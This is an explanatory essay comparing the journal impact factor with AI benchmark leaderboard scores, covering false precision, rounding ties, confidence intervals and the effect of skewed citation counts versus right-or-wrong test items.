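# Rankings by a single number without confidence intervals: the journal impact factor and AI benchmark leaderboards

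## How an impact factor and a benchmark score are computed

The journal impact factor (JIF) is a yearly measure of how often researchers cite a scientific journal's recent contents. The analytics company Clarivate computes it for thousands of journals and ranks them by it. An AI benchmark score is the share of a fixed set of questions that a model answers correctly, and testers rank models by this score. Both figures are averages over a limited number of papers or questions. Publishers of both usually print the average alone, without indicating how much chance might have affected it.

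### The journal impact factor

Clarivate takes the JIF from Web of Science, its database of scholarly publications and the references in them. Clarivate's *Journal Citation Reports Reference Guide* (2026) defines the figure for 2025 as a fraction:

$$\text{JIF}_{2025} = \frac{\text{citations made in 2025 to anything the journal published in 2023 and 2024}}{\text{number of articles and reviews the journal published in 2023 and 2024}}$$

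The numerator counts citations from journals, conference proceedings and books to any item in the journal, including editorials and letters. The denominator counts only research articles and reviews, which Clarivate calls "citable items". The impact factor uses citations made in one year to items published in the previous two, so it mixes papers that have been out for almost three years with papers that have been out for little more than one.

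In one of Clarivate's worked examples, a journal has 1,015 citable items and 4,810 citations. Clarivate excludes four of the citations because they come from or point to retracted papers, then divides the remaining 4,806 by 1,015 to get 4.735. It publishes this as 4.7, having moved from three decimal places to one in its 2024 release. The published figure would have been the same with the four citations included. In another example, a journal has only ten citable items and ten citations, so excluding two citations lowers its impact factor from 1.0 to 0.8.

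Dividing citations by papers gives only approximately the mean number of citations per paper, because the numerator includes citations to items that the denominator leaves out. Larivière and Sugimoto (2018), in *The Journal Impact Factor*, recomputed the 2016 figures of several journals, counting only the citations they could match to an article or review. *Nature* dropped from 40.140 to 33.243 and *Cell* from 30.410 to 27.564. Much of the gap comes from references that probably pointed to a real paper but had a wrong volume, page or author name. Across all journals, the matched and official figures are closely correlated (an R² of 0.96, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relation), so treating the JIF as a mean is a fair approximation for most journals, though a rougher one for *Nature* and *Science*.

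Eugene Garfield and Irving Sher devised the journal impact factor (JIF) in the early 1960s to help them choose journals for the Science Citation Index, a new index of who cites whom. A plain count of articles or citations would have favoured big journals. Dividing citations by the number of papers let them include small, influential ones. *The History and Meaning of the Journal Impact Factor* (2006), by Garfield, shows the effect in a table for 2004. *Nature* had 56,255 citations to 1,748 papers, a JIF of 32.2. The *Annual Review of Immunology* had 2,674 citations to 51 papers, and its JIF of 52.4 put it at the top of the list. When the first *Journal Citation Reports* appeared in 1975, Garfield recommended it to librarians deciding what to stock and to authors deciding where to publish.

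Universities later used the JIF to evaluate individual researchers. *Use of the Journal Impact Factor in academic review, promotion, and tenure evaluations* (McKiernan, Schimanski and colleagues, 2019) examined the promotion rules of 129 universities in the United States and Canada. The JIF or a closely related term appeared in the rules of 23% of them, and of 40% of the research-intensive ones. Of the 30 universities that mentioned it, 26 supported its use in at least one document, and 19 linked it to quality. *Regional and institutional trends in assessment for academic promotion* (Lim, D’Ippoliti and colleagues, 2025) examined 532 promotion policies from 121 countries and found that 92% judged research output by some quantitative measure, a much broader category than the JIF. Larivière and Sugimoto describe Chinese schemes that also tied financial rewards to the JIF, in which one article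 in *Nature* or *Science* could earn up to 20 times an annual salary. Garfield wrote that using journal impact to evaluate individuals "has its inherent dangers", and Clarivate warns in its own guide that the JIF does not reflect how often anyone cites a particular article.

### Benchmark scores, leaderboards and composite indices

A benchmark consists of *items*, questions or tasks that the tester scores one at a time. One small, widely used benchmark takes its items from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong high-school students. *AIME 2026* documents a version with 30 problems, 15 from each of that year's two papers. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program can mark a response by comparing it with the correct number. A correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0.

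The *benchmark score* is the mean of the item scores, so a model that solves 24 of the 30 problems scores 80%. Evaluators often report only this proportion, according to *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's summary of its 2026 report. Each problem on a 30-item test is worth about 3.3 percentage points, according to *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025), so a model that takes the test once can score 80.0% or 83.3% but nothing in between.

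Some benchmarks give partial credit. In one test of office workflows run by the company Artificial Analysis, the model's score on each task is the fraction of objectives it completed, or zero if it broke a rule. The benchmark score is still the mean of the task scores, but each can fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

A *leaderboard* is a table that lists models in order of their scores. The testing company Vals AI runs a typical one for AIME, although it has stopped adding new models because the best ones now get nearly every problem right. In the April 2026 version, *AIME*, the leading model has 98.13% and the next two have 96.88% each. The highest possible score below 100% on one pass through 30 problems is 96.67%, so the leader's score must be an average over several passes or a larger set of problems. The leader is ahead by 1.25 points, less than half the value of one problem on a 30-item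 test.

A *composite index* combines a model's scores on several benchmarks into one number. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a current index that is a weighted average of nine evaluations. Knowledge work, coding, science and general ability each make up a quarter of the weight. One test in the general category has 3,000 questions, while one of the two science tests has 40 problems and still carries 10% of the index.

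Thirty items is therefore at the low end for a benchmark, but not extremely unusual. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, note that older benchmarks often had hundreds or thousands of fairly easy questions, while tests of advanced or specialised ability tend to be smaller because expert-written items are expensive. Their examples include FrontierMath, with around 300 research-level mathematics problems, and MLE Bench, with 75 machine-learning competitions.

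Written as a formula, the benchmark score and (with the approximation already described) the JIF are the same thing:

$$\bar{x} = \frac{x_1 + x_2 + \dots + x_n}{n}$$

For a journal, $x_i$ is the number of citations to paper $i$ and $n$ is the number of papers. For a benchmark, $x_i$ is the score on item $i$ and $n$ is the number of items. The publisher then ranks the means. Clarivate does this within subject categories, and also divides each journal's rank by the size of its category to place it in a quartile. The ranks don't show how far apart the means are. In Clarivate's illustration of a ten-journal category, the sixth and seventh journals have JIFs of 1.1 and 1.0, while the eighth and ninth have JIFs of 0.9 and 0.6.

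### Standard error, confidence interval and coverage

A mean conceals how much the numbers behind it differ. Take Clarivate's ten-paper journal, which has eight citations after the two deductions. Its mean is 0.8 if eight papers have one citation each, and it is also 0.8 if a single paper has all eight. The *standard deviation*, written $s$, tells these cases apart. To compute it, take each value's distance from the mean, square the distances, average the squares, and take the square root. When eight papers have one citation each, $s$ is 0.4. When one paper has all eight citations, $s$ is 2.4, six times as large. (For samples, statisticians usually divide the sum of squares by $n-1$ instead of $n$, which would raise both values by about 5%.)

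The *standard error* is the typical size of the chance error in the mean itself. It depends on how much the individual values vary and on how many of them there are:

$$\text{SE} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Averaging more values reduces the standard error because high and low values partly cancel. The error shrinks only with the square root of the number of values, so a tester needs four times as many items to halve it. The formula also makes the substantial assumption that the values are independent draws from one source.

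For the model with 24 right answers out of 30, 24 item scores are 0.2 above the mean of 0.8 and six are 0.8 below it, so $s$ is again 0.4. Bowyer and colleagues give a shortcut for right-or-wrong items, $s = \sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the model's score as a fraction. Dividing 0.4 by the square root of 30 gives a standard error of 0.073, or 7.3 percentage points. On a test with 3,000 items, the same score of 80% would have a standard error of 0.73 percentage points.

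A *confidence interval* turns the standard error into a range. The usual 95% interval is the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard errors:

$$0.80 \pm 1.96 \times 0.073 \approx 0.66 \text{ to } 0.94$$

The figure 1.96 comes from the normal distribution, or bell curve, which has 95% of its area within 1.96 standard deviations of the centre. It applies here because the mean of many independent draws closely follows a bell curve, whatever the shape of the distribution they come from (the central limit theorem). For this model, the interval contains every score from 20 to 28 right answers.

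The "95%" describes how the method performs over many uses. Suppose testers repeated the exercise many times, each time with 30 fresh problems of the same kind, and computed an interval from each set of results. If the method works as advertised, 95% of those intervals would contain the model's true long-run success rate on such problems. This does not mean that the true rate has a 95% chance of lying between 66% and 94%, because the method gives no probability for a single interval.

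*Coverage* is the share of intervals that contain the true value. It can fall below the stated 95%, for instance when $n$ is small and the bell curve fits badly. Nobody can measure coverage directly on a real model, because its true success rate is unknown, so Bowyer and colleagues simulated it. They fixed a true success rate, generated many sets of right and wrong answers from it, computed an interval for each set, and counted how many of the intervals contained that rate.

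### The question the two numbers raise

Larivière and Sugimoto list technical faults that scholars have found in the JIF, including the skew of citation counts (a few papers collect most of the citations), false precision, missing confidence intervals, and the mismatch between numerator and denominator. Researchers make some similar complaints about AI benchmarks. *MÖVE* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for the German public sector, notes that leaderboards typically rank models without uncertainty estimates. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) adds that rankings within a single benchmark can vary for several reasons.

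The impact factor and a benchmark score share a formula, but that doesn't show which of the impact factor's defects benchmark scores also have. Neither bibliometrics nor AI evaluation has established the answer for the other field, so the comparison here is an argument built from both literatures. A paper can collect thousands of citations, while a right answer never scores more than 1. A tester who doubts a benchmark score can also write new problems of the same kind and run the model again, but no one can repeat a year of citations.

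## Decimal places, ties and missing intervals

Clarivate (2023) announced on 28 June 2023 that its new release showed the journal impact factor (JIF) to one decimal place instead of the three that people had ridiculed for years. Its slides for the release listed the benefit of the change as "Removes false precision". Clarivate's 2026 guide dates the change to the 2024 release, but the 2023 announcement clearly places it in the 2023 release. Clarivate did not change the figures for earlier years, so impact factors for 2021 and before still have three decimals.

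False precision means printing more digits than the underlying measurement can support. Removing the extra digits is easier than working out how far the remaining ones can be trusted, and Clarivate did not add a confidence interval to the journal impact factor.

### Why the impact factor had three decimals

Impact factors were reported to three decimal places to break ties. Garfield wrote in 2006 that this precision was "questionable", but that it reduced the number of journals with an identical rank. He added that it mattered very little whether anyone quoted *JAMA*'s 2004 impact factor as 24.8 or 24.831. *JAMA* had 18,648 citations that year to the 751 papers it had published in the previous two years, so one more citation would have made the figure 24.832.

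Specialists in research metrics objected to this use of the digits. The Leiden Manifesto, ten principles for research evaluation that Hicks, Wouters and colleagues published in 2015, uses the JIF as its example of false precision. It argues that it makes no sense to separate journals by very small differences, because citation counts vary at random and scholars have long debated what they mean, and concludes that "only one decimal is warranted". In Eos in 2017, Brooks Hanson, then head of publications at the American Geophysical Union, called the three decimals "ridiculous and unscholarly" given the true uncertainty, and complained that Clarivate released the figures without indicating whether differences between journals were significant.

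Clarivate has since followed the manifesto's advice on decimals, but the manifesto recommended cutting digits only as a minimum, for indicators whose error nobody can quantify. Where someone can quantify the error, it recommended publishing error bars. The JIF's error may be quantifiable, because Clarivate's database records which paper each citation points to, except for references it can't match, and a basic standard error needs little more than that.

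### Ties and quartiles after rounding

Clarivate expected rounding to produce many more ties and presented this as an advantage. Clarivate's *A primer on ties in the JCR*, written before the 2023 release, applied the rounding to the 2021 figures for two subject categories.

| Category | Journals | Tied journals, three decimals | Tied journals, one decimal | Distinct ranks, one decimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
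| Entomology | 100 | 4 | 83 | 42 |
| History | 48 | 0 | 31 | 27 |

History journals have low impact factors, from 0.2 to 4.9 in this sample. With one decimal place, that range has only 48 possible values for 48 journals, and the journals are not evenly spread across them.

Tied journals all get the best of the positions they occupy. If two journals tie for third place, both are third and the next one is fifth. Rounding can therefore improve a journal's rank but can't worsen it. This also affects quartiles, because Clarivate assigns them by rank. The top quartile in History ends at rank 12. If a tie covers positions on both sides of that cutoff, every tied journal goes into the top quartile.

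In the History example, the quartiles went from 12 journals each to 14, 10, 14 and 10. Two journals rose from the second quartile to the first and two from the fourth to the third, without gaining any citations. In Entomology, a larger category with a wider range of impact factors, only two journals changed quartile.

Angela Cochran, a scholarly publisher, discussed the plan in The Scholarly Kitchen in July 2022. Cochran observed that journals in the middle of a category are often only hundredths or thousandths apart, which was already "a virtual tie". But readers without a subscription to Clarivate's reports had relied on the long figures and the ranks, and would lose some of their ability to compare journals. Nandita Quaderi, the editor-in-chief of Web of Science, replied that there would be "a lot more ties", especially in the lower quartiles, and that these would encourage people to look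 at other indicators.

Quaderi also explained that Clarivate would show any impact factor of 0.049 or lower as "<0.1", so that no journal would have a published figure of 0.0. This range comes only from rounding and doesn't allow for chance.

Ties made by rounding are also a poor guide to which journals are close together. Journals with impact factors of 1.451 and 1.549 both appear as 1.5 and share a rank. Journals at 1.549 and 1.551 are about fifty times closer, yet they appear as 1.5 and 1.6 and get different ranks. Two journals are in a *statistical tie* when the data do not establish which is really higher. Identifying such a tie requires an estimate of the chance error, which rounding does not provide.

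### Resolution and uncertainty

One way to judge a decimal place is to ask whether a single citation can change it. A 2014 study in *Scientometrics* applied this test to the journals in the 2008 *Journal Citation Reports*, adding one citation to each journal's total or removing one and checking which decimal place changed. By this test, three decimals were largely appropriate for about two-thirds of the journals. Egghe (2014) gives mathematical explanations for the results in *Comments on the paper of J. M. Campanario*.

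One citation changes a journal's impact factor by $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of papers. For a journal with 100 to 1,000 papers, that is a change of 0.001 to 0.01, which normally shows up first in the third decimal place. Fewer decimals are enough to show the change for a much smaller journal, while even three may be too few for a much larger one.

This result and the Leiden Manifesto concern different properties, which explains the apparent contradiction between them. The test measures *resolution*, the smallest change that the published figure can show. The manifesto mainly concerns *uncertainty*, how different the figure might have been by chance. A bathroom scale that displays grams has fine resolution, but the grams aren't informative if two readings of the same person differ by half a kilogram.

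In Clarivate's worked example, a journal has 1,015 papers and 4,806 citations, so one citation changes its impact factor by about 0.001. The example doesn't include citation counts for individual papers, but if we assume a standard deviation of 8 citations per paper, the standard error of the impact factor is about 0.25.

$$\text{SE} = \frac{8}{\sqrt{1015}} \approx 0.25$$

The 95% confidence interval is then 4.735 ± 0.49, or roughly 4.24 to 5.23. A reader who sees only "4.7" might reasonably take it to mean something between 4.65 and 4.75. The confidence interval is about ten times as wide. With a standard deviation of 4 instead of 8, it would still be about five times as wide. (The calculation treats the journal's papers as a random sample from a larger supply, which is itself open to dispute.)

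The difference between two journals' impact factors is less certain than either figure, because both contain chance error. For independent estimates, the standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the squared standard errors. For two journals like this one, that is 0.35, so their impact factors would have to differ by about 0.70 before a 95% interval for the difference excluded zero. Journals with impact factors of 4.7 and 5.2 would be statistically tied, even though they are five steps apart on Clarivate's scale.

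Rounding to one decimal place introduces a typical error of about 0.03, which increases a standard error of 0.25 by less than 1%, so the rounded figure is almost as good an estimate as the full one. The number of decimals also can't indicate how uncertain a figure is, because it's the same for every journal. A journal with this standard deviation would need about 98,000 papers for its 95% interval to be as narrow as the range that "4.7" suggests (4.65 to 4.75), and nearly a billion to justify three decimals in the same way.

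One decimal place is still a reasonable choice. Scientists commonly round a result to roughly the place where its standard error begins, and 0.25 begins in the first decimal. This journal's impact factor could reasonably be reported as "4.7, standard error 0.25", but Clarivate prints only the 4.7.

### How many digits a benchmark score can support

Benchmark scores have the same two properties. On a test with $n$ right-or-wrong items, each item is worth $100/n$ percentage points. The table below compares the value of one item with the standard error for a model that scores 80% in a single pass, using the formula already given for such items. The item counts for all the tests except AIME come from Artificial Analysis, which runs or used to run them.

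| Test | Items | Value of one item (points) | Standard error at 80% (points) | Standard error, in items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 30 | 3.3 | 7.3 | 2.2 |
| CritPt v2, hard subset (research physics) | 40 | 2.5 | 6.3 | 2.5 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 198 | 0.5 | 2.8 | 5.6 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 500 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 8.9 |
| HLE-Diamond (expert questions) | 1,000 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 12.6 |
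| AA-Omniscience (factual knowledge) | 3,000 | 0.03 | 0.7 | 21.9 |

Adding items improves both columns of points, but not at the same rate. The value of one item shrinks in proportion to $n$, while the standard error shrinks only with its square root. Dividing one by the other gives the standard error measured in items:

$$\frac{s/\sqrt{n}}{1/n} = s\sqrt{n}$$

Larger benchmarks are more accurate, but they also allow more decimal places that carry no useful information about which model is better. A tester with 3,000 questions can truthfully report 80.03% for one model and 80.07% for another, but the difference is one question, and the standard error of each score is about 22 questions. The same formula gives a standard error of about 255 citations for the journal with 1,015 papers.

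The problem is easier to see on small tests. A single pass through 30 questions has only 31 possible results, so "83.3%" uses three digits to report a count of 25. "25 out of 30" would be better because it also shows how small the test was. The ordinary method of computing a confidence interval also works poorly on tests this small, so testers need other methods.

Repeating a test allows finer differences between scores but adds no new problems. Artificial Analysis has each model attempt the 40 physics problems five times, so each of the 200 attempts is worth 0.5 points, instead of the 2.5 it would be worth in a single run. The AIME leaderboard that Vals AI published in April 2026 probably has scores with two decimals for the same reason. Its top scores of 98.13% and 96.88% match 471 and 465 right answers out of 480, which could be 16 runs through 30 problems.

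### What leaderboards print in 2026

AI leaderboards have no common format, and even a single organisation can use several. Artificial Analysis, for example, publishes the widely quoted Intelligence Index, as well as other rankings with intervals.

People usually quote the index as a whole number. When Artificial Analysis (2026) updated the index in August, it gave the leading model, Claude Opus 5, a score of 63. Later that month Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, reported that Qwen 3.8 27B had scored 52, the same as GPT-5.6 Luna and one point below GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, two models many times its size.

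Whole numbers avoid the appearance of great precision, but they create the same kind of ties as Clarivate's rounding. Two models at 52 could be almost a full point apart, while models at 52 and 53 could differ by almost nothing or by nearly two points. Willison's main point doesn't depend on such differences, because it was remarkable for such a small model to come anywhere near the larger ones. The scores are much weaker evidence for a buyer choosing between models at 52 and 53.

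The index is also quoted to one decimal place. Raschka, who keeps a gallery of language models, lists Mistral Large 4 with a total of 26.0 under version 5.0 of the index. Its four category scores, which count equally, are 40.6, 18.9, 13.0 and 31.7, and they average 26.05. Raschka explains that such mismatches come from rounding and from a rating that Artificial Analysis freezes for the index but may later revise elsewhere. These bookkeeping choices affect the first decimal place, apart from any effect of chance. Changes in grading can also affect scores, which rose slightly when the August update introduced new AI models to mark the answers.

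A few problems on a small test can move the index by a full point. On the physics test, which carries 10% of the weight, a model that goes from failing one problem on all five attempts to solving it on all five gains 2.5 points on that test and 0.25 on the index, so four such problems are worth a full index point. One more correct answer among the 3,000 factual questions adds about 0.003 points to the index through the accuracy component.

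None of the totals quoted here has a confidence interval, but Artificial Analysis does compute them for rankings based on head-to-head comparisons, in which people or AI judges choose the better of two outputs. A statistical model turns these choices into an *Elo rating*, which is higher for models that win more often or against stronger opponents. Artificial Analysis shows 95% confidence intervals on its image and video leaderboards, where people vote without knowing which model made which output. It also computes intervals for GDPval-AA, a test of professional work, and for a test in which models design short videos in code.

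Artificial Analysis says the intervals for its video-design test "reflect the sampling of comparisons, not variation across briefs or repeated runs". A brief is the description of the video that the model has to make. More comparisons would narrow the intervals even if the set of briefs stayed the same, so a reader who used them to predict the ranking on new briefs would be too confident. Few leaderboard notes are this explicit, and an interval without such a note can mislead readers much as an unwarranted decimal place does.

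Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own benchmark tests, puts error bars in its main plots. It runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond, and reports one model's mean score as 0.55 ± 0.03. The bars extend one standard error in each direction, although Epoch AI calls this a confidence interval. If the errors follow a bell curve, that range covers about 68% of cases, not 95%. If the 0.03 is also one standard error, the 95% interval for this model is about 0.49 to 0.61. A reader who compared Epoch AI's bars with Artificial Analysis's 95% bars without checking the definitions would think Epoch AI's results were about twice as certain as they are.

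Epoch AI also has a composite index, the Epoch Capabilities Index, built from 41 benchmarks. The data table published with one of its analyses lists the low and high ends of each model's confidence interval. So a composite index can be published with intervals, though readers who see the index only in a headline may never see them. The analysis looks at how long each model held first place. It finds that GPT-4 led for roughly a year after March 2023, and that the next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months.

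## Skewed citation counts and right-or-wrong answers

Most papers receive few citations and a few receive far more, partly because researchers tend to find and cite work that others have already cited. Those few papers supply most of the citations behind a journal impact factor (JIF). No single item can dominate in this way on a test where every answer scores 0 or 1. Most benchmark scores therefore avoid the problem of skew, but it does affect scores measured in dollars or hours.

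### How few papers make up the mean

Seglen (1992) found that the most cited 15% of a journal's articles receive half of its citations, and the most cited half receive nearly 90%. Seglen (1997), in *Why the impact factor of journals should not be used*, repeated the figures for medical readers and showed the skew in three biochemical journals. With these shares, in a journal with a JIF of 3.0, the top 15% of papers would average 10 citations each, the next 35% would average 3.4, and the bottom half would average 0.6.

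Seglen found that the most cited 15% of papers bring in half the citations. In *sick of impact factors* (2012), a widely cited post on the blog site Occam's Typewriter, Stephen Curry of Imperial College London misread this to mean that only those papers beat their journal's average, leaving "fully 85%" below it. The next group in the example averages 3.4 citations, so at least some of its papers must also be above the journal's average of 3.0.

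Curry later helped to produce a better figure in a 2016 study of 11 journals with JIFs from under 3 to over 30. *Measuring Up*, by three of his co-authors, Kiermer, Larivière and MacCallum, reports that between 65% and 75% of the papers had fewer citations than their journal's JIF. The journals' citation distributions overlapped heavily, so two papers from journals with very different JIFs could easily have the same number of citations. Larivière and Sugimoto extended the count to every journal with a 2016 JIF. In nearly 73% of these journals, between 20% and 40% of the papers reached the JIF. At least half the papers reached it in only 141 journals.

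Citation counts are also skewed across the literature as a whole. Antonoyiannakis (2019), in *Impact Factor volatility to a single paper*, collected the 2017 citations to 3,088,511 papers that 11,639 journals had published in the previous two years. The mean was 2.92 citations, but 31% of papers had none and more than half had at most one. Only 1,383 papers, about one in 2,200, had 100 or more. The standard deviation was 8.12, almost three times the mean.

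### What one paper can do to a journal

Suppose a journal has $N$ papers and a JIF of $f$, and then gains one more paper with $c$ citations. Antonoyiannakis gives the change in its JIF as

$$\Delta f = \frac{c - f}{N + 1}$$

Adding a paper with 100 citations would raise a 50-paper journal's impact factor from 3.0 to 4.9, but a 50,000-paper journal's only from 3.0 to 3.002. Most journals are near the small end of that range, and half of those in the data had published fewer than 130 papers in two years.

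To measure the effect on real journals, Antonoyiannakis removed each one's most cited paper and recalculated the mean. (The means include only citations to identifiable papers, so they differ slightly from the official JIFs.) The top paper had raised the mean by more than 0.5 in 381 journals, and by more than 25% in 818. In 1,292 journals, about one in nine, the top three papers together had raised it by more than half. Antonoyiannakis (2019), in *How a Single Paper Affects the Impact Factor*, lists some of the extreme cases:

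| Journal | Papers in two years | Citations to top paper | Mean with it | Mean without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *CA: A Cancer Journal for Clinicians* | 53 | 3,790 | 240.1 | 171.8 |
| *Journal of Statistical Software* | 171 | 2,708 | 21.6 | 5.8 |
| *Acta Crystallographica C* | 351 | 2,499 | 8.6 | 1.5 |
| *Chinese Physics C* | 477 | 1,075 | 2.9 | 0.6 |
| *Computer Aided Surgery* | 10 | 9 | 1.1 | 0.2 |

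A paper does not have to be famous to raise a journal's average. In the last journal, which had ten papers, nine citations to one of them multiplied the average by five.

These results show how much a JIF depends on one paper, but not how much it depends on luck. Removing the most-cited paper always lowers the average, and some journals regularly publish a hugely cited paper. A handful of papers produce the position of *CA: A Cancer Journal for Clinicians*, but that position is not an accident of one year, because the journal already had the highest JIF in 2016, at 187.

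### Journal size and the central limit theorem

In *Impact Factors and the Central Limit Theorem*, Antonoyiannakis (2018) considers journals formed by drawing $n$ papers at random from all those published. Their citation averages would scatter around the overall mean with a standard error of $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of citations across all papers. Small journals would therefore fill both the top and the bottom of a ranking, while very large ones would end up near the middle. The same thing happens with schools. The Bill and Melinda Gates Foundation once paid to encourage the break-up of large schools because small ones were surprisingly common among the best performers, but small schools were also more likely to be among the worst.

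The size of the effect depends on $\sigma$, which the 2018 paper estimates at about 25 from rough samples of the Web of Science and the 2019 paper calculates as 8.12 from every paper in its data. The second figure is more trustworthy. If $\sigma$ is 8.12, the average for a journal of 130 randomly drawn papers would have a standard error of 0.71, and 95% of such journals would have averages between about 1.5 and 4.3.

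In the 2017 data, 4,046 of the 11,639 journals had an average of 1 or less, far more than random drawing could produce. Real journals differ from random draws because they specialise in fields with different citation habits, and their editors and referees choose what to publish. Antonoyiannakis accepts this, and points out that *Nature* and *Science* score above the random range year after year.

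The evidence from rankings is also mixed. Among 8,825 science journals in 2016, those with at most 2,000 papers in two years held all of the top 100 places and all of the bottom 1,315. But by Antonoyiannakis's counts, only about 100 journals on the list were larger than that. If the list were shuffled at random, small journals would hold all of the top 100 places about three times in ten. Chance is a much less likely explanation for why no larger journals were in the bottom 1,315. But journals with 2,000 to 10,000 papers held 44 of the top 1,000 places, when an even spread would have given them about 11. That fits selection by editors and authors better than random drawing.

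The theorem shows that a small journal's average is less stable than a large one's if their papers' citation counts vary equally, but it can't show that a small journal at the top of a ranking got there by chance.

### Does skew make the impact factor useless for judging a paper?

Seglen mainly objected to judging an article, or its author, by the JIF of the journal. The objection is that if most papers' citation counts are far from the average, the average is a poor guide to any one of them. *Science deserves to be judged by its contents, not by its wrapping* retested Seglen's work on a much larger population of researchers and confirmed that a journal's citation impact only weakly predicts the citations of its articles. David Colquhoun of University College London called it "statistically illiterate to characterize very skew distributions by their mean" in the published discussion of *Statistical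 modelling of citation exchange between statistics journals*, by Varin, Cattelan and Firth.

Waltman and Traag (2021), in *Use of the journal impact factor for assessing individual articles*, reply that the conclusion doesn't follow. An evaluator usually wants to know an article's value, however defined, and a citation count is only an imperfect sign of it. Even if the JIF is a poor guide to an article's citations, it could still indicate the article's value as well as the citations do, or better.

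In an example from Waltman and Traag's 2017 preprint, two journals publish 100 articles each. Journal A has 80 valuable articles and journal B has 20. An evaluator tries to pick out the valuable ones, either by taking the 100 most cited articles or by taking everything in journal A, which has the higher JIF.

- If citations classify articles correctly 90% of the time, the most cited 100 include 90 valuable articles. Journal A supplies 80, so citations are the better guide.
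- If citations are correct only 70% of the time, the most cited 100 include 70 valuable articles. Journal A still supplies 80, so the JIF is better.

Journal A keeps its higher JIF in both cases because errors in individual citation counts largely cancel out over 100 articles. Simulations with skewed citation counts gave similar results. The JIF did better than citation counts when peer review was at least moderately accurate and citations were at least moderately inaccurate. A weighted average of the JIF and citation counts did better than citation counts alone, except when citations were almost perfectly accurate.

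The main question is therefore why citation counts within a journal differ so much. If the articles differ greatly in value, the JIF hides those differences, as Seglen thought. If they are similar in value and citations are noisy, the JIF removes some of the noise. Waltman and Traag don't claim to know which is closer to the truth, and say the answer probably varies by field and journal. They mention a British comparison in which two journal-level indicators other than the JIF matched expert judgements of articles about as well as citations did. However, the experts could see which journal had published each article, and this may have influenced them.

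This reply succeeds against the argument from skew, but it doesn't show that universities should judge people by the JIF. Waltman and Traag say that practice is often "highly problematic" because of how it changes researchers' behaviour. The reply also doesn't make the JIF more stable. It relies on journals having enough papers for the errors to cancel out, which is doubtful for a journal whose average depends on one paper.

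### Why right-or-wrong items limit the damage

Waltman and Traag add in a footnote to the preprint that critics should talk about variance, the square of the standard deviation, rather than skewness. Citation counts could be symmetrical and still be so spread out that few papers were close to the mean. Variance is also the better starting point for benchmarks, because right-or-wrong scoring limits how large it can be.

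Squaring the formula already given for the standard deviation of right-or-wrong items, with $p$ as the model's score, gives

$$p(1-p) = \frac{1}{4} - \left(p - \frac{1}{2}\right)^2$$

The squared term can't be negative, so the variance is never more than 1/4 and the standard deviation is never more than 0.5. It reaches 0.5 when the model gets exactly half the items right. Partial credit can't break the ceiling. Squaring a number between 0 and 1 never makes it larger, so for any set of item scores $x$ in that range with mean $p$,

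$$\text{variance} = \text{mean of } x^2 - p^2 \le p - p^2 = p(1-p)$$

When answers are scored right or wrong, a tester can calculate the largest possible standard error before running a model: $0.5/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ independent items, or 5 percentage points for a 100-item test. Nobody can calculate such a limit in advance for a journal, because next year's most cited paper might have 50 citations or 5,000.

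An item marked right or wrong scores at most 1, which limits how much it can change the mean. If a journal with 100 papers and a JIF of 3.0 adds one paper with 300 citations, its total citations double from 300 to 600 and its JIF rises to $600/101$, or about 5.9. If a model scores 50% on a 100-item test and then gets one added item right, its score rises only to $51/101$, or about 50.5%. Changing an existing answer from wrong to right on a test of $n$ items adds exactly $1/n$ to the score, or one percentage point here, which is the most any single item can change it.

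The two cases also differ in how the possible loss from one new item compares with the possible gain. A new paper with no citations would lower the journal's JIF only from 3.0 to 2.97, so the possible gain from one paper is about a hundred times the loss. On the test, a wrong answer to the new item would lower the model's score by half a point, as much as a right answer would raise it. At a score of 80%, a right answer adds 0.2 points and a wrong one subtracts 0.8, so the loss is still only four times the gain.

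An interval can also give much less warning of a rare extreme value in citation data than in right-or-wrong scores. Suppose the journal's original 100 papers have a standard deviation of 4 citations. The ordinary 95% interval around its JIF of 3.0 is then about 2.2 to 3.8. Adding the 300-citation paper raises the JIF to 5.9 and widens the interval to about 0.2 to 11.7. If such papers appear occasionally, the first interval was far too narrow, but the original data contained no sign of them. No unseen item on a right-or-wrong test can be that extreme, though the bell curve can still fit badly when a score is close to 0% or 100%.

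Another advantage of right-or-wrong scoring, which leaderboards rarely use, is that the mean determines the spread. If a leaderboard prints the number of items next to a single-pass score, readers can compute a basic confidence interval. They can't do this from a JIF and a paper count, because journals with the same mean can have very different spreads.

The median, the usual remedy for skew, doesn't work for benchmarks with right-or-wrong answers either. Antonoyiannakis recommends replacing the JIF with the median, the citation count of the middle paper, because one extreme paper barely affects it. But when each item is scored 0 or 1, the median is 1 for every model that gets more than half the items right, so a model with 51% correct would tie with one with 99%.

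None of this makes benchmark scores precise. Antonoyiannakis remarks that the effects of journal size would be too small to matter if $\sigma$ were 100 times smaller. A benchmark's $\sigma$ is at most 0.5, but its error can still matter because scores range only from 0 to 1 and leading models are often only one or two percentage points apart. The error has to be judged against those gaps. For scores near the middle of the scale, a test does have a smaller error relative to the mean than a journal with as many papers. With 130 items and a score of 50%, the 95% margin is about 17% of the score. For a journal with 130 papers and the mean and standard deviation of the 2017 data, it is about 48% of the JIF, and the journal would need nearly eight times as many papers to match the test.

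Small benchmarks still produce more extreme scores by chance than large ones do, for the same reason that small journals do. But while a small journal with an unstable average can be ranked against a large one with a stable average, the models on a leaderboard normally all answer the same number of items. If two models take the same 30-item test, neither is more likely to reach the top because it answered fewer items.

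### Where skew comes back

Some benchmarks have no such ceiling because they measure quantities such as profit, cost or the time a task takes. Suppose a tester puts two models in charge of 20 simulated shops each and ranks them by average profit. Model A makes $100 in 19 shops and $5,000 in the other. Model B makes between $280 and $320 in every shop, with an average of $300. Model A ranks first with an average of $345, although Model B does better in 19 of the shops.

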